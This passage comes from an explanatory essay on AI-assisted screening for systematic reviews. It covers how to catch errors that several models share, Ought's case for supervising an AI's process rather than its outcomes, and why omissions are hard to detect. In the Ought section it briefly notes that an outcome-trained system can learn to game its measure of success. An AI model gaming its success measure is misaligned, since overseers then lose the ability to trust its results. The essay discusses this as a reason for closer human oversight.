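Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models about a statement and its opposite, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must both be wrong about one of the two. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the method caught 30% to 78% of their shared errors, depending on the data.

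Checking whether a model's answers are consistent is a poor way to catch omissions. If the model has missed the number of dropouts reported in a paper, it will consistently give the wrong answer, "yes" when asked whether the number is missing and "no" when asked whether it is reported.

### Checking the steps instead of the result

Ought, the organisation whose founders built the literature-research tool Elicit, argues that people should supervise how an AI works instead of judging only what it produces. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* contrasts systems made of steps that people can understand and check with systems that are trained on their final results and work out their own methods.

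Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes an AI that advises a business. Its developers could train it to choose whatever has led to high returns, or to imitate decisions that a human supervisor evaluates with AI tools and approves in advance. Ought prefers supervising the process, partly because results are often unavailable, as with long-range forecasts and policy decisions, and partly because a system can learn to game the measure of success.

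Readers have always judged a systematic review by its protocol, its search and its reasons for excluding papers, because nobody has a list of all the relevant studies to compare it with. An AI that records the same steps gives Daniel many small claims to check instead of one large one, and a good number of them will be easy to check because a single passage can prove them.

How well this works against omissions that every model shares depends on their cause. Suppose the eligibility criteria require "reminders by text message", and all the models reject trials that combined texts with phone calls. Daniel will see the same reason repeatedly in the list of exclusions, and he can correct the rule once to recover all those trials.

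If the models instead misread one badly written abstract, that record will be marked "not a randomised trial" in the list, just like 300 records that really aren't randomised trials. Daniel can find the mistake only by reading the abstract. Recording the steps lets him check each one but doesn't reduce their number, so he still has to read everything or take a sample. He can at least use the list to decide where a larger sample would be worthwhile, for instance among records whose abstracts don't describe the study design.

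A study that the search never returned is even harder to find, because it won't appear in a sample of the rejected pile or in the list of exclusions. A competing search is more useful than either check, though it may miss the study too. In the review of disease outbreaks that Dullea and colleagues tested, a librarian who started again with a different method found several studies that the first search had missed, even though an expert had already reviewed that search.
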